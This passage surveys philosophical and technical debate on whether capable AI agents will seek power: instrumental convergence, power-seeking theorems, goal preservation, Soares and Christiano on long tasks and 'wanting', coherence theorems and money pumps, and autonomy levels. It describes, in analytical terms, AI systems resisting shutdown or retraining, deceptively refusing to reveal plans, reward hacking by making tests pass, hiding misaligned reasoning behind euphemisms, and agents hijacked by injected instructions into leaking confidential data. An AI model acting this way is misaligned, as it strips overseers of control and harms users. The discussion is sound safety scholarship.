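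Thorstad accepts that such failures happen and may escape notice, but he doubts that they could become catastrophic. Many of the examples involve very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. When Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it listed sensible research strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. He also expects misgeneralization to become rarer as developers train systems on a wider range of situations. A model trained on text about nearly every subject can easily explain why it would be a mistake to hoard keys.

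A model's statement that it would refuse a harmful plan is weak evidence of how it acts. Carlsmith's program that tries to lose at chess could learn what people mean by "good" without changing its moves. Developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests, so a refusal in conversation mainly shows that this training works in conversation. A system with harmful goals would also have a reason to refuse, since, as Thorstad concedes, it "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans". A safe system and a deceptive one would therefore probably give the same answer.

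Tests that score only what a model writes have a similar weakness. InstrumentalEval, for example, gives a model six kinds of task based on the classic convergent goals, and a second model judges how far each response reflects those goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which uses the test, describes it as a probe of outputs. The paper also takes the view that the safety concern survives the philosophical critiques, but that the critiques change what proponents of the concern have to show with evidence. Records of what agents do during long tasks with real tools are better evidence than their answers to hypothetical questions.

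### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that applies without knowing exactly which goals an agent will have. Across most rearrangements of an agent's rewards, its best policy tends to keep its options open, and so to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seeking control over humanity. Resistance to shutdown could explain why people would fail to stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why an agent would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that shutting AI systems down will be catastrophically difficult.

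Still, an agent's resistance to shutdown would matter even if it didn't want control over humanity, because its operators would lose their simplest way of stopping whatever else it was doing wrong.

Thorstad's next objection is that designers could easily fix the problem the theorem describes. The machine in the earlier example could shut itself down or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. Its designers could replace the shutdown state with a network of 99 states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. In each state the machine counts sheep in a slightly different way, and it can stay in one state or move between them but never leave the network. Of the 102 final states, 99 are now in Dreamland, so if each is equally likely to have the highest reward, the machine should go there about 97 per cent of the time. If real agents would behave like this, designers can make them harmless by adding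 a Dreamland. If real agents would instead notice that the 99 states are practically the same and value them alike, then counting states doesn't predict what agents do, which undermines the original result too.

A defender of the theorems can accept that agents would treat Dreamland's sheep-counting states as alike. Those states are alike because nothing outside the machine depends on them, whereas an agent that stays on can affect the world in ways that matter to many goals. Tarsney compares the ranges of outcomes an agent could bring about, so on his approach a thousand ways of producing the same outcome give the agent no extra power. This reply assumes that the agent's goal concerns the outside world, which is true of most goals people would pay an agent to pursue.

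Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not rearrangements of them. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, many more rearrangements favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same would be true of a superintelligent AI with a decent, imperfect capacity for moral learning.

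This comparison assumes much of what is in dispute. Children come with dispositions that their parents don't have to install, while developers have to produce an AI system's dispositions through training and then check whether they succeeded. Tarsney needs only the modest claim that if agents tend by default to seek power, developers can't be extremely confident, before they first deploy a capable agent, that they have trained the tendency out of it. He is unsure whether training it out will be hard.

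### What an agent with random desires would choose

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from an assumption more favorable to the case for danger. He supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are completely random, although he thinks it reasonable to expect that an AI trained for a task will want to do that task. He then asks what the agent would choose. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth the time and risk of pursuing.

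In his model, each way the world could turn out gets a random number for how much the agent wants it. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. Under these assumptions, an agent making a one-off decision between any two options is equally likely to prefer either one.

With three or more options, a bias appears if the numbers follow a bell curve. An option with one certain result is worth a single random number, which may be very high or very low. An option with fifty possible results is worth the average of fifty random numbers, which usually lies near the middle. The predictable option is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of the three. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three options have a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being the best. This bias doesn't obviously favour acquiring resources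 or technology. It may even count against self-improvement, since an agent can't easily predict what it would choose once it became more intelligent.

Gallow also finds a bias towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes, today's is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits. Turner and colleagues proved something similar, but Gallow shows that this bias needn't lead an agent to protect its own life. He imagines a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. An agent that survives the round faces the same choice again. If the agent settles on a complete plan in advance, it is much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

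He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. He concludes that the biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

The most questionable assumption in Gallow's model is that the agent's desires are independent of each other. The agent can care about how a result comes about as well as about the result. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might therefore dislike pausing to seize more computers, and the model assumes it is as likely to dislike this as to like it. This assumption removes much of what makes resources useful. An agent that cares only about the final number of digits will prefer more computers whenever they produce more digits, and developers who reward agents for results may well produce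 such agents.

Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so random preferences about actions needn't cancel the general usefulness of power. He also thinks exact probabilities hardly matter, since a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about". Gallow's model can't rule out such a chance, because it assigns no probabilities to the decisions the agent would face.

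### When more resources stop helping

Gallow's agent might want anything, but many ordinary goals need very little. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, builds an objection on this fact. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, which roughly means making success more probable. That definition needs a baseline. Comparing an action with doing nothing seems natural, but sometimes doing nothing is the way to succeed. An applicant who will get a job only if he doesn't pester the university promotes his goal by doing nothing, although doing nothing can't be better than itself. Sharadin therefore compares specific alternatives. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

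P(G given A) > P(G given B)

An agent with almost any goal will do better with extreme resources than with none. This makes it dangerous only if it has to choose between the two, and people could avoid that by making moderate resources easy to get. Sharadin compares the usual argument to a warning about a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, cooking and eating people will serve him better than cooking and eating poison, but we needn't fear him unless he has nothing else to eat. An agent that preferred extreme resources to moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but plenty of goals give no reason for that preference. For example, a person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

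Unlike buying gum, which is cheap and has a clear end, increasing a company's profits is a goal that an agent never finishes. Sharadin anticipates this objection. He replies that we have no reason to expect most of a superintelligent agent's goals to be like that, and that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without any knowledge of the goals. He is right about Bostrom's argument, but a company deciding what to build can take an agent's goals into account. Many of the jobs for which companies want capable agents are large and open-ended, so the safety of those agents would depend partly on whether designers can specify when the agent has done enough.

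### Whether rational agents protect their goals

Bostrom's list includes preserving one's goals as well as acquiring resources. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent might work on the Riemann hypothesis until noon, then drop that goal and start forecasting the weather. It takes the means to its goal before noon, and afterwards it no longer has a goal that requires mathematics. It never neglects a goal it has, so changing the goal isn't a failure of instrumental rationality.

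An agent that thought a future action was morally wrong might have a reason not to become one that would do it. Southan replies that defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on this, because their thesis doesn't assume objective moral facts.

The objection is weaker if the agent's goal already covers the time after the change. A critic in an online discussion of the paper describes an agent that maximizes

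E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and V₀ is how the agent values states now, which it applies to the whole future. If this agent could block the retraining at five minutes to noon and doesn't, it neglects a goal it still has then. The critic expects developers to build such agents, because humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for very useful AI that isn't.

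Gallow also finds that random desires tend to favour their own preservation. In his example, an agent chooses between a and b, and changing its desires would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever it prefers. So it compares one outcome (a, with changed desires) with the better of two others (a or b, with its present desires). If all three values are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three. An agent built to care about long-term results would often have a reason to protect its goals, though Southan, Ward and Semler may be right that rationality alone doesn't require it to.

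### Giving agents their goals in plain language

The way people communicate goals to an agent also matters. In a 2023 paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. According to Tarsney's summary, they claim that such agents are easier to align reliably than agents produced by reinforcement learning.

To train an agent on a numerical reward, developers have to turn what they want into a formula, and the agent may exploit any difference between the two. A language agent receives its goal as a sentence, and its language model interprets that sentence using what it has learned about people and morality. Thorstad draws on this argument to claim that language models are much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. A user who asks for a cure for cancer shouldn't have to add that the agent mustn't give anyone tumours. The written goal is also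 easy to inspect, as the party planner's was in Smallville.

This is an advantage over a system guided only by a score. But the two kinds of agent have become harder to separate, because developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning before anyone gives them a task in English. The model that interprets the task may have learned habits from that training that aren't written in any file. For example, a coding model rewarded when a program passes its tests might learn to make the tests pass without fixing the program, even if it understands the user's request perfectly. So the argument is strongest for agents whose goals are actually in the text, and it gets weaker the more reinforcement learning has shaped the model.

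Giving an agent its goal in plain language also makes the goal easy to replace. The agent may take instructions from the wrong text, such as a web page or an email that an attacker has written.

### Harm from error, misuse and delegated authority

An attack of that kind requires no unusual desire on the agent's part. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, explain the risk by how much control people hand over. They sort AI systems into five levels, according to how much of a program's course the model determines:

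| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | The whole program |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist |
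| Fully autonomous agent | Writing and running new code | Nothing once it is running |

The same mistake does more damage at higher levels of autonomy. If a simple processor displays a wrong account number, a person may notice it before paying. A tool-calling system may pass the number straight to a payment program, and a multi-step agent may base its next twenty actions on the payment. Small error rates also compound. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. Mitchell and colleagues add that language models can respond differently to similar situations, and that this inconsistency compounds too.

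Misuse becomes more harmful for similar reasons. Mitchell and colleagues describe hijacking, in which a malicious third party instructs an agent to send out confidential information. The attacker can then use the information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more victims. The hijacker only has to redirect the authority the user has already delegated, without giving the agent a lasting goal of its own. A user with bad intentions can misuse the agent directly. In both cases, trusting the system too much makes things worse because people are slower to catch what it does.

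Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems able to write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Such freedom could let a system override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, although they acknowledge that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and need less guidance.

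Their evidence is a set of research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted by the values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They therefore inferred the link between autonomy and risk by reasoning, not from measured accident rates. The levels also barely reflect what an agent is connected to. A router that decides whether a hospital pump delivers a drug could kill someone, while a fully autonomous agent on an isolated computer might harm nobody. A sensible limit on autonomy would have to account for the agent's access to money, machinery and other people's data.

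On this account, the agent's goals still matter. Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage from its errors, whatever its goals are. But if the agent is capable enough to get around the restrictions, they protect people only as long as it has no reason to try.

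## The case that capability brings wanting with it

If the danger depends on which goals an agent has, the safest option might be a system with no goals at all. Two arguments suggest that this option disappears as systems become more capable. The first is that a system can't finish long, difficult tasks without steering towards a result, and a system that steers reliably already wants something in the behavioural sense. The second is that an agent whose choices don't undermine each other must act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

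### Long tasks and obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who thought this should reassure anyone who had predicted dangerous agents. The models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Soares thinks the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks are more or less the same fact.

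Suppose an AI has to get a bridge built. The steel supplier might go bankrupt, a survey might find soft ground under a pier, or the council might cut the budget. The AI can't know in advance which of these will happen, so it can succeed only if, after each surprise, it works out what has changed and finds another way to get the same bridge built. If it switched goals after every surprise, it would rarely finish anything. So an AI that reliably gets bridges built despite such obstacles already wants them built, in the behavioural sense.

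Soares borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. Soares treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree. In his view, a chess engine that wins however its opponent moves already has some of it within the game.

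Soares had argued earlier that a system usually can't avoid steering by writing out a complete plan for people to follow, because the plan would be far too big. A biologist planning twenty experiments, each with three possible results, would need instructions for 3²⁰ sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion. Whoever wrote the instructions would also have to work out what to conclude from every surprising result, including those that never occur. Keeping the reasoner running takes much less work, because it only has to deal with the results that actually come in.

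Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target a system learns to steer towards needn't be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and for a long time an observer might have thought that people were trying to do that. Then people invented birth control, which showed that they had been pursuing good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends, things that used to go along with having descendants. Soares expects an AI's goals to be a similar mix. He expects its developers to discover this only after they have built something very good at getting round obstacles, which will include their attempt to shut it down.

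Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wrote a critical review of Soares's post in 2024, but he agrees with the post's central point. He illustrates it with two people looking at the same AI. An investor is disappointed that it can't found and run a company, and a safety researcher is relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals on its own. In Byrnes's view, making the AI able to run a company would also make it pursue long-term goals on its own.

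But Byrnes doesn't think the post shows that disaster follows. An agent could want both to finish the bridge and to act with integrity, and the second desire could take priority whenever they conflict. An agent's desire to finish its task might also, in principle, never make betraying its developers look attractive. Or people could stay in the loop and not build such agents, despite the economic pressure to build them. The post discusses none of these possibilities. It supports the more limited claim that a system able to handle long, unpredictable tasks by itself will be steering towards something.

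### Answering for a goal and having it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought even this connection was overstated. Suppose people can ask a system which action would produce the most X on average, and it answers well. It is still unclear whether the system wants X, but people can test this by asking the same question about Y. If its answers still favor X, it wants X in a sense that should worry people. If it answers just as well for Y, it may only be good at predicting the consequences of actions, with the goal coming from whoever asks.

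For example, a health service might ask such a system how to deliver vaccines as quickly as possible, and the next day ask how to deliver them using the least fuel. If the system wanted fast delivery for its own sake, its second answer would favour fast routes that waste fuel. If the second answer is as good as the first, nothing in the system's behaviour suggests that it cares about speed or fuel.

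This also offers a way around the problem of enormous plans, since people can ask the system for one action at a time in the question-and-answer loop described earlier. Soares had considered this arrangement and didn't find it reassuring. People wouldn't be able to check most of the steps, because a good step in a complicated plan often makes no sense by itself. If they carry out the steps anyway, the system is in effect steering, even if it only answers questions, and they need to be sure what it is steering towards.

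Soares makes a good point about trust, but it leaves Christiano's question open, because a system could produce obscure steps towards whatever goal people name without preferring any of those goals. However, people who can't follow the steps will find it hard to tell such a system from one that favours a goal of its own.

Christiano does expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. This tendency should grow with general competence and doesn't depend on long tasks in particular, so developers get evidence about it every time they train a new language model.

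He thought some of that evidence already counted against Soares. If AI systems couldn't do long tasks, their apparent lack of desires wouldn't favor either side, since both would predict it. But they were completing longer and longer tasks and still didn't seem to want anything in the sense that matters for danger. He asked Soares to name a task that an AI couldn't do until it wanted things, and suspected the answer would be something as remote as going to the moon. He wasn't impressed by the example of foreshadowing, because a writer can decide what will happen, note it, and then add hints while writing the earlier chapters.

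Another participant in the discussion accepted that Soares's argument holds for plans that have to cope with events in the real world, but wasn't sure it applied to design. An AI could find a good shape for a turbine blade by testing millions of shapes in a simulator. The search is long and difficult, but the system never has to recover from a surprise, such as a supplier going bankrupt. If many valuable tasks are like this, people could get a lot of use from systems with very little wanting of the kind Soares describes.

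### Whether people can see and change what an agent wants

Some participants defended Soares by noting that his claim was modest. They argued that an agent that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something. They agreed that this would be very safe, but Soares claimed in his title only that the ability to do long tasks correlates with wanting, not that the wants would be hidden or uncontrollable.

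Christiano replied that in this sense the language models of 2023 already wanted things. When asked how to achieve X, a model would suggest a method, and if an obstacle came up, it would suggest a way around it. That makes it hard to see what Soares meant by saying that the models showed little sign of desire. It also makes the conclusion much less alarming, because the arguments for danger depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, and a user can change what such a system wants by typing a different prompt. Christiano accused Soares of relying on two meanings of "want". An AI that completes a long task must have "wanted" to complete it, almost by definition, but it doesn't follow that the AI "wants" anything in the sense that would lead it to undermine safety tests.

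This is a fair objection to anyone who treats Soares's argument as a complete case for danger. Once both sides accept the weaker meaning, their remaining disagreement is about whether people will be able to see and change what capable agents want.

One participant argued that it was at least plausible for a system as a whole to pursue a long-term goal even if the language model inside it, the part that nobody understands, did not. The participant compared the model to a short-sighted employee with a manager who thinks about the long term. Suppose developers want an agent to achieve an objective that takes six months. Rather than reward the final result, they have a person review one hour of the agent's work at a time and rate how useful the actions look for the objective. An agent trained this way seems more likely to want a good rating for the hour, or something close to it, than to want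 the final result.

A critic answered that companies work because their employees do want things, such as to satisfy their bosses, who in turn want to satisfy their own. The participant agreed, but said that desires for near-term results are much less dangerous than desires for distant ones. An employee who wants a good review this afternoon has little reason to spend months secretly preparing to take over the firm. This reply depends on how well agents can be trained with reviews of short stretches of work. If they do much worse than agents trained on final results, developers will be tempted to switch, although waiting months for every reward is slow and expensive.

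Both sides agreed that a lot of reinforcement learning would weaken these assurances. Besides giving the model goals that aren't in any prompt, it might make the agent's written reasoning a less reliable guide. One of Soares's defenders was already studying whether a system might use euphemisms when reasoning about its own misalignment. Their agreement about reinforcement learning matters more now than in 2023, because developers now use so much of it.

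### What would count as evidence

The participants tried to find predictions that would distinguish the two views. One gave a 70 per cent probability that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that judges preferred, at least half the time, to novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which was which, or language models that agreed with people at least 70 per cent of the time on similar tasks. The participant was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, AI systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together these estimates imply a probability of about 60 per cent that an AI would write such novels without becoming much more of an agent than the models of the time.

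The first half of this prediction is easy to check, but the second isn't, because nobody could agree on how to measure whether something is tool-like. One critic thought the disagreement was almost entirely about how to define "tool-like", and that science was a long way from being able to define it. The participant who made the prediction suggested asking several alignment researchers to rate how much the system seemed to want things.

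Another participant proposed a more principled test, which is whether it is useful to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the world outside its task. A calculator has no such preferences. It turns inputs into outputs the same way whatever happens elsewhere, even if someone installs it in a machine that pursues a goal. On this test, a language model after pretraining is close to a calculator, but a system trained by reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards isn't.

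Soares had also made a prediction that he admitted was only loosely related. He didn't expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to come up with certain ideas about what a superintelligent machine should do. One such idea is that the machine should work out what people would want if they understood more, because they can't write down everything they value. A model that reached this idea independently would have shown some ability to think deep and novel thoughts. But it could have that ability and still want nothing, so the result would be better evidence about capability than about desire.

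AI agents have since learned to do much longer tasks. Both sides expected this, so it doesn't favor either one. It would be more useful to observe how agents respond when users change the agents' goals or get in their way.

Some evidence bears on the first step of Soares's argument, that long tasks require a system to adjust when things change. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that success at such tasks depends on simpler abilities, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability. It tests these abilities with small computer-generated exercises and compares models' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for models to fix. Scores on one adaptability exercise, taken from developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench results, and three other exercises had correlations above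 0.8.

These results are preliminary, and they are what Soares would predict. But better models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on two tests can be closely correlated even if neither ability depends on the other. An agent could also be excellent at adapting its methods to a fault it has been told to fix without having any goal of its own.

### Coherence and money pumps

The second argument applies to agents regardless of how long their tasks are. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. A very capable agent, the argument goes, won't choose a dominated strategy, because by its own standards it would be giving something up for nothing. Mathematicians have supposedly proved that only expected utility maximizers are sure to avoid dominated strategies, so a very capable agent will behave like an expected utility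 maximizer. Writers on AI safety call the supposed proofs coherence theorems, and they often predict that such agents will gather resources and resist being switched off.

The usual illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they leave it worse off. Suppose a travel-booking agent prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo and Cairo to Athens, and will pay £1 to exchange a ticket for one it prefers. It starts with a ticket to Cairo and pays £1 to swap it for Berlin, £1 to swap Berlin for Athens, and £1 to swap Athens for Cairo. It now has its original ticket and £3 less, and a trader who repeats the cycle a hundred times will take £300.

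An agent with circular preferences can get stuck in a loop even without a dishonest trader to money-pump it. For example, if it prefers being near apples to being near bananas, bananas to carrots, and carrots to apples, it might walk between them forever when it finds all three in one room.

An agent that keeps spending its money on circular trades will soon have little left for anything else, so it would be a weaker competitor and people would have less reason to worry about it. This is true even if the agent likes paying for tickets. A sceptic could reasonably argue that such an agent isn't irrational, because it has lost nothing by its own standards. The money pump shows only that an agent can't consistently hold circular preferences and also care more about keeping its money.

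### Options an agent can't rank

Avoiding circular preferences isn't enough to make an agent an expected utility maximizer. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. An agent can fail this condition even if it always has to choose something, because it can pick one of two options without ranking them.

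Someone with offers of a teaching job and a nursing job may be unable to say that either is better, even after the school offers her another £500 a year. The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If she were indifferent, the smallest improvement would settle the matter, just as adding a penny to one of two identical £10 notes would. An agent with a preferential gap can't be an expected utility maximizer, because a maximizer lacks a preference between two options only when their utilities are equal. The utility of the nursing job would have to equal that of the teaching job both with and without the extra £500, but the teaching job has a higher utility with the extra money.

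Agents with gaps in their preferences seem open to a money pump of their own. The agent starts with A+, which is the same job as A but with more money. It doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may accept an offer to exchange A+ for B. It doesn't prefer B to A either, so it may then accept an offer to exchange B for A. It ends up with A when it could have kept A+.

This pump is weaker than the circular one. The travel agent has a reason to make every trade, because each one gets it a ticket it likes better. The agent with a gap in its preferences has no such reason to accept either exchange. It could refuse one without acting against any of its preferences, and then it would never end up with A.

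### Thornley's objection

In 2023, Thornley used this weakness to attack the whole argument. He claimed that no coherence theorems exist, if a coherence theorem is one proving that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose dominated strategies. He went through the results that writers on AI safety usually cite and found that each proves something else:

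| Result | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent acts as if it maximized expected utility exactly when its preferences meet the theorem's conditions | Any statement that agents who break the conditions lose out |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but the agent's probabilities are derived from its preferences | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | Any restriction on preferences |
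| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any restriction on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | No policy dominates an agent's policy exactly when that policy maximizes expected utility under some suitable set of probabilities | An argument that preferences are complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

The last result comes closest because it concerns dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents that already have complete preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility maximization from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked the need to assume complete preferences.

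Money pumps might fill this gap in the argument. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022, with one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. But his pumps for the other conditions assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the argument depends heavily on the pump for completeness. Thornley argues that an agent can escape every pump of that kind by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When the agent gives up A+ for B, it has turned down A+, which it likes more than A, so it refuses to exchange B for A and keeps the nursing job.

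The rule would be a poor defence if it sometimes made the agent act against its own preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, provided the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C).

Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. If it looks ahead, it will go on only if at least one of B and C isn't worse than A. After turning down A, it would face a conflict only if it preferred B to C but the rule forbade B and left it with C. The rule forbids B only if B is worse than A. But then C, which is worse than B, would also be worse than A, so the agent wouldn't have gone on.

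### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied that the missing pieces were easy to supply. The circular pump gives an agent a reason to have transitive preferences, and a second pump gives it a reason to have complete ones. If the agent had no preference between two things, it shouldn't object to a swap, so he would swap them in whichever direction helped him take its money. Adding these two pumps to the complete class theorem would produce at least one coherence theorem, which is all he needed to refute the claim that there are none.

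Thornley answered that an agent following his rule *would* object, since the rule tells it to refuse the second swap. He also pointed out that the circular pump shows only that strict preferences shouldn't run in a circle, and an agent can avoid circles without having fully transitive preferences. For example, it might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C.

A commenter then proposed a money pump for that agent. Asked to choose between A and C, the agent sometimes takes C. It then pays a penny to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A. It ends up with A, but two pence poorer than if it had taken A at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that knew these offers were coming would realize that taking C leads to A minus two pence, and would take A immediately. But he conceded that he had become less sure that advanced AI systems will know their trades in advance.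 If they don't, this pump may give a reason to expect transitive preferences, but it doesn't give a reason to expect complete ones, and completeness was the condition he mainly wanted to question.

Yudkowsky's other complaint was that Thornley's examples were too thin to show anything. A rock can't be exploited either, because it has no preferences, but nobody would cite a rock as a counterexample. He wanted an example of a system powerful enough to steer the future that doesn't maximize expected utility and doesn't choose dominated strategies, and he wanted to see the actual choices it would make.

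Another participant described an agent that may partly meet this demand. It collects apples and bananas and prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. It prefers three apples and two bananas to two of each, but it can't rank three apples and one banana against one apple and three bananas. If it trades the first of these baskets for the second, Thornley's rule stops it from later accepting two apples and one banana. The agent could be arbitrarily intelligent, and it would keep working to get more fruit. The participant asked why anyone should expect an expected utility maximizer to beat it, and how confident Yudkowsky was that this must happen.

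Thornley has the stronger argument about the theorems. Nobody in the exchange derived expected utility maximization without assuming completeness or something that plays the same role. But one critic suggested that people who tried to build the most powerful agent they could, without precisely understanding what they were doing, would probably get something very close to an expected utility maximizer, and Thornley said this could well be right. He mainly disputed the claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences must close them as it becomes more capable. This matters to him because he has proposed using such gaps to design agents that accept being shut down.

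The fruit collector also shows that the dispute settles little about whether capable agents want things. It wants fruit in the behavioural sense and might pursue it as persistently as any maximizer. If Thornley is right, capable agents' desires can take more forms, but the agents he describes still have desires.

### Fitting a utility function to any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem, which would remain even if every agent had to maximize expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his argument before replying to it. Consider a creature that just twitches on the ground. Define a utility function over complete histories of the world, in which h stands for a history:

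U(h) = 1 if the creature does in h exactly what it would in fact do at each point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

The creature always gets a utility of 1, the highest available, so it is a perfect expected utility maximizer. The same trick works for any behaviour, even that of apparent victims of money pumps. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where she began, but she hasn't made a mistake if she wanted a trip to Paris.

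If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, we can't predict anything about what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. In particular, we can't infer that it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, behaving consistently across situations and gathering resources. Even a creature that only twitches would maximize some utility function, and it threatens nobody, so maximizing expected utility doesn't by itself make an AI dangerous.

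Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that any behaviour *could* be coherent. She thinks it is a mistake to use Shah's argument to predict what advanced AI will be like. The argument shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

She also argues that an agent that looks coherent from outside can be incoherent inside. Her example is an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for evening visits and morning classes she can't attend. An outsider could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal, perhaps one that values agreeing with salespeople. But if the assistant's decisions really come from preferences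 for saving money and for better memberships, and it weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is still wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Preferences can differ even when behaviour is the same. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are happy sitting there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Only the second car is likely to drive off when the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, two AI systems could behave identically today and differently later, because one of them contains a conflict that it will eventually resolve.

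Grace describes three ways the pressure could act. An agent might notice and correct its own inconsistencies. Designers, or a selection process that favours success, might remove them. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace then suggests that this would tend to make agents more goal-directed. An agent willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to resolve the inconsistency by coming to value one exact sequence of trades for its own sake, or by acquiring an unrelated desire. It therefore ends up with much the same preferences as before and wastes less in pursuing them. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps replacing its chief executive. One expands into textiles, and the next shuts down everything outside the core business. The company would get further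 if it kept any one of them.

Grace's reply is a good one if Shah's argument is read as a forecast. She sets aside another use of his argument, which is to show that people could deliberately build a coherent system with no ordinary goals. Her reply is also weaker against an agent with gaps in its preferences. If such an agent follows Thornley's rule, it wastes nothing by its own standards, so it has no obvious reason to close those gaps. Any pressure to do so would have to come from designers or competitors.

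Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still reliably make inconsistent choices between certain pairs of gambles. Machines might change much faster, since engineers have already built computers that do things humans took that long to develop. She adds that the argument doesn't obviously apply to a system that has behavioral tendencies but no preferences. But the people who use such a system do have preferences. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money, and the owner has a reason to make the system more consistent.

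## The case for tools and question-answering systems instead of agents

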